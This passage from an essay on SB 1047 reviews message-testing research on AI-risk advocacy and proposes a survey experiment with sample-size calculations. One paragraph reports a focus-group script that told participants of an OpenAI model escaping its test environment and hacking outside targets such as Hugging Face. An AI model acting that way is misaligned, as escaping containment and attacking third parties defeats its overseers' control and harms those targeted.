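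Ng also wrote that job loss and harm to children motivate people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), whose lead author works at the Seismic Foundation, tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that jobs and children were the strongest themes and extinction was the weakest. If the post's account of the lab's trial is right, the claim about children did not come from that trial, so Ng or Weiss-Blatt may have had both studies in mind.

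Ng's description of the purpose is close to the lab's own. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding appeal on Manifund, Social Change Lab promised to identify at least three to five concerns and framings that make people more willing to mobilise, and to advise AI advocacy groups on using them. Its founder had worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. This is all public, and seat belt campaigns use the same methods. But a legislator who receives a thousand letters about children and chatbots would have reason to ask whether the organisers chose that subject out of concern or because it tested well.

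The practice fits the idea of a sect poorly. A movement that drops its central prophecy because it scored 14 is behaving like a political campaign. An opponent could answer that the movement still believes the prophecy and has changed only its public messaging, which is roughly what From the New World had claimed about the backers of SB 1047.

The other side tests messages too. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the consultancy Teneo for people who want to win "the AI argument" in Britain, tested arguments in favour of AI. Only one produced a measurable change, raising support for AI from 45 to 56 per cent. Teneo also asked technology professionals which arguments would persuade the public or politicians, and fewer than 2 per cent could identify more than half of the best ones. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 British adults, played five policy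 messages to people and recorded their reactions in real time.

The American research closest to SB 1047 used the same technique. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, held separately for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, showing researchers which sentences please or annoy them. Participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Two of the six, a duty to report dangerous incidents and the ability to shut an AI down in a crisis, resemble duties in SB 1047. The others were federal testing, tighter export controls on chips, state laws where Congress doesn't act, and more local say over data centres.

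This agrees with Nathan Calvin's 2024 remark that nobody needed to find the Terminator plausible to back the bill. It is weak support, though. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and people in focus groups hear one another's opinions. They had also just listened to a script written to make the policies appealing. Engagious names no client in its summary, but it calls one script "pro-safety" and looks for the most compelling case for "safety guardrails", so whoever paid probably wanted regulation. Engagious reports that the rival "techno-optimistic" script was full of weak arguments, but a script written by people who held that view might have done better.

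The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard the story. Many were horrified, and a danger that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed real to them.

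Engagious changed other things between the rounds, so the result doesn't establish that an incident persuades people where an authority doesn't. The August script also admitted that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it dropped a weak argument about AI making people dumber. The result still suggests a weakness in how supporters argued for SB 1047. In 2024 they had no such incident to describe, so they relied heavily on the names of worried experts, which made their argument easier to attack by attacking the experts.

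Conservatives in both rounds also preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. That preference may help explain why SB 1047 had received so little support in a poll question about "state bureaucrats", and it is a reason to include a bill's details when testing how its backers' reputation affects support for it.

### An experiment with eight versions of one article

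The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Participants would read a news article of about 500 words on a state AI bill that imposes the main duties in SB 1047's final text. The bill would have an invented number and state, so that nobody recalls the real one. Three features of the article would vary independently, each with two options, making eight versions.

The first thing to vary is the religious wording. A plain version of the article might report that a sponsor's founders "believe advanced AI could cause human extinction", while the other says its "devotees preach" that an "AI apocalypse" is coming. Both versions report the belief so that readers' reactions to the words can be separated from their reactions to the idea.

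Half of the articles would also state that one couple's foundation had given the sponsor $12.5 million. The rest would fill the same space with a neutral detail, such as the location of the sponsor's offices. Finally, half would explain the safety plan, the outside audit, the 72-hour deadline and the $100 million threshold, and the other half would describe the bill's progress through committee at the same length.

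Participants would then rate the bill from 0 to 100 and rate how honest, competent and motivated by money its backers are. They would also say how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and answer a few factual questions about the bill. Half should rate the bill first and half the backers first, since people who have just called someone dishonest may feel obliged to mark down that person's bill. Any attention check has to come before the article, because the religious version might annoy some readers so much that they stop paying attention, and excluding them would bias the comparison.

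How many people would it take? Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. For two groups of equal size, the total number of participants is then

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 31.4 / d²

Here d is the effect divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers differ. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. If 60 per cent of people would otherwise support the bill, an effect of 0.1 lowers support by about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Detecting it takes about 3,140 people. Because every participant sees some version of all three changes, the same 3,140 people are also enough to test the funding facts and the details.

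It would be more interesting to know whether the religious words harm a bill less among readers who know what it requires. Testing that means comparing two differences, each measured on half the sample, which doubles the uncertainty. Making up for that takes four times as many people.

| Effect to detect | Roughly, from 60% support | People needed for the average effect | People needed to show that details change it by this much |
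|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 points | 792 | 3,144 |
| 0.1 | 5 points | 3,144 | 12,560 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 12,560 | 50,240 |

The totals are rounded up so that all eight versions have the same number of readers. A sample of 12,560 seems the sensible choice. It is not much bigger than the 10,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and it could detect an average effect of about two and a half points. If the experiment found no effect, the margin of error on the religious wording would be under two points, small enough to conclude that one article's vocabulary hardly matters.

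Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for its message tests. It isn't clear whether that number was the total or the number in each of two countries, so the price was about $8 or $4 a person. At those rates, the participants would cost between $52,000 and $103,000, less than a third of what Think Big PAC spent on its ICE advertisement against Alex Bores.

If the religious words lowered readers' ratings of the backers but not of the bill, readers would be separating the two, and complaints about the coverage would mostly be about fairness to the people in it. If ratings of the bill fell too, but only among readers who hadn't seen its provisions, the reporters' omissions would be as much at fault as their choice of words. A fall among readers who had seen the provisions would be the strongest evidence that the framing distorts judgement. If only the funding facts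 changed readers' ratings, it would be hard to call those readers misled, for the reason Lupia's voters illustrate.

A follow-up could more closely follow Kesselheim's study of doctors by varying the bill's quality. Some readers would get a version with a real defect, such as the February text's rule that covered cheap models if they performed well enough, and readers with sound judgment should rate it lower. If talk of devotees and apocalypse narrowed the gap between the ratings of the good bill and the bad one, it would be making readers worse at telling the two apart, which is a more serious harm than making them dislike both. Asking everyone again a week later would show whether the effect fades, as it did in de Vreese's study.

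Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure the public's response, not that of the people who decided SB 1047's fate. If all 120 California legislators took part, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, or 25 percentage points of support, which is larger than any plausible choice of adjectives would produce.
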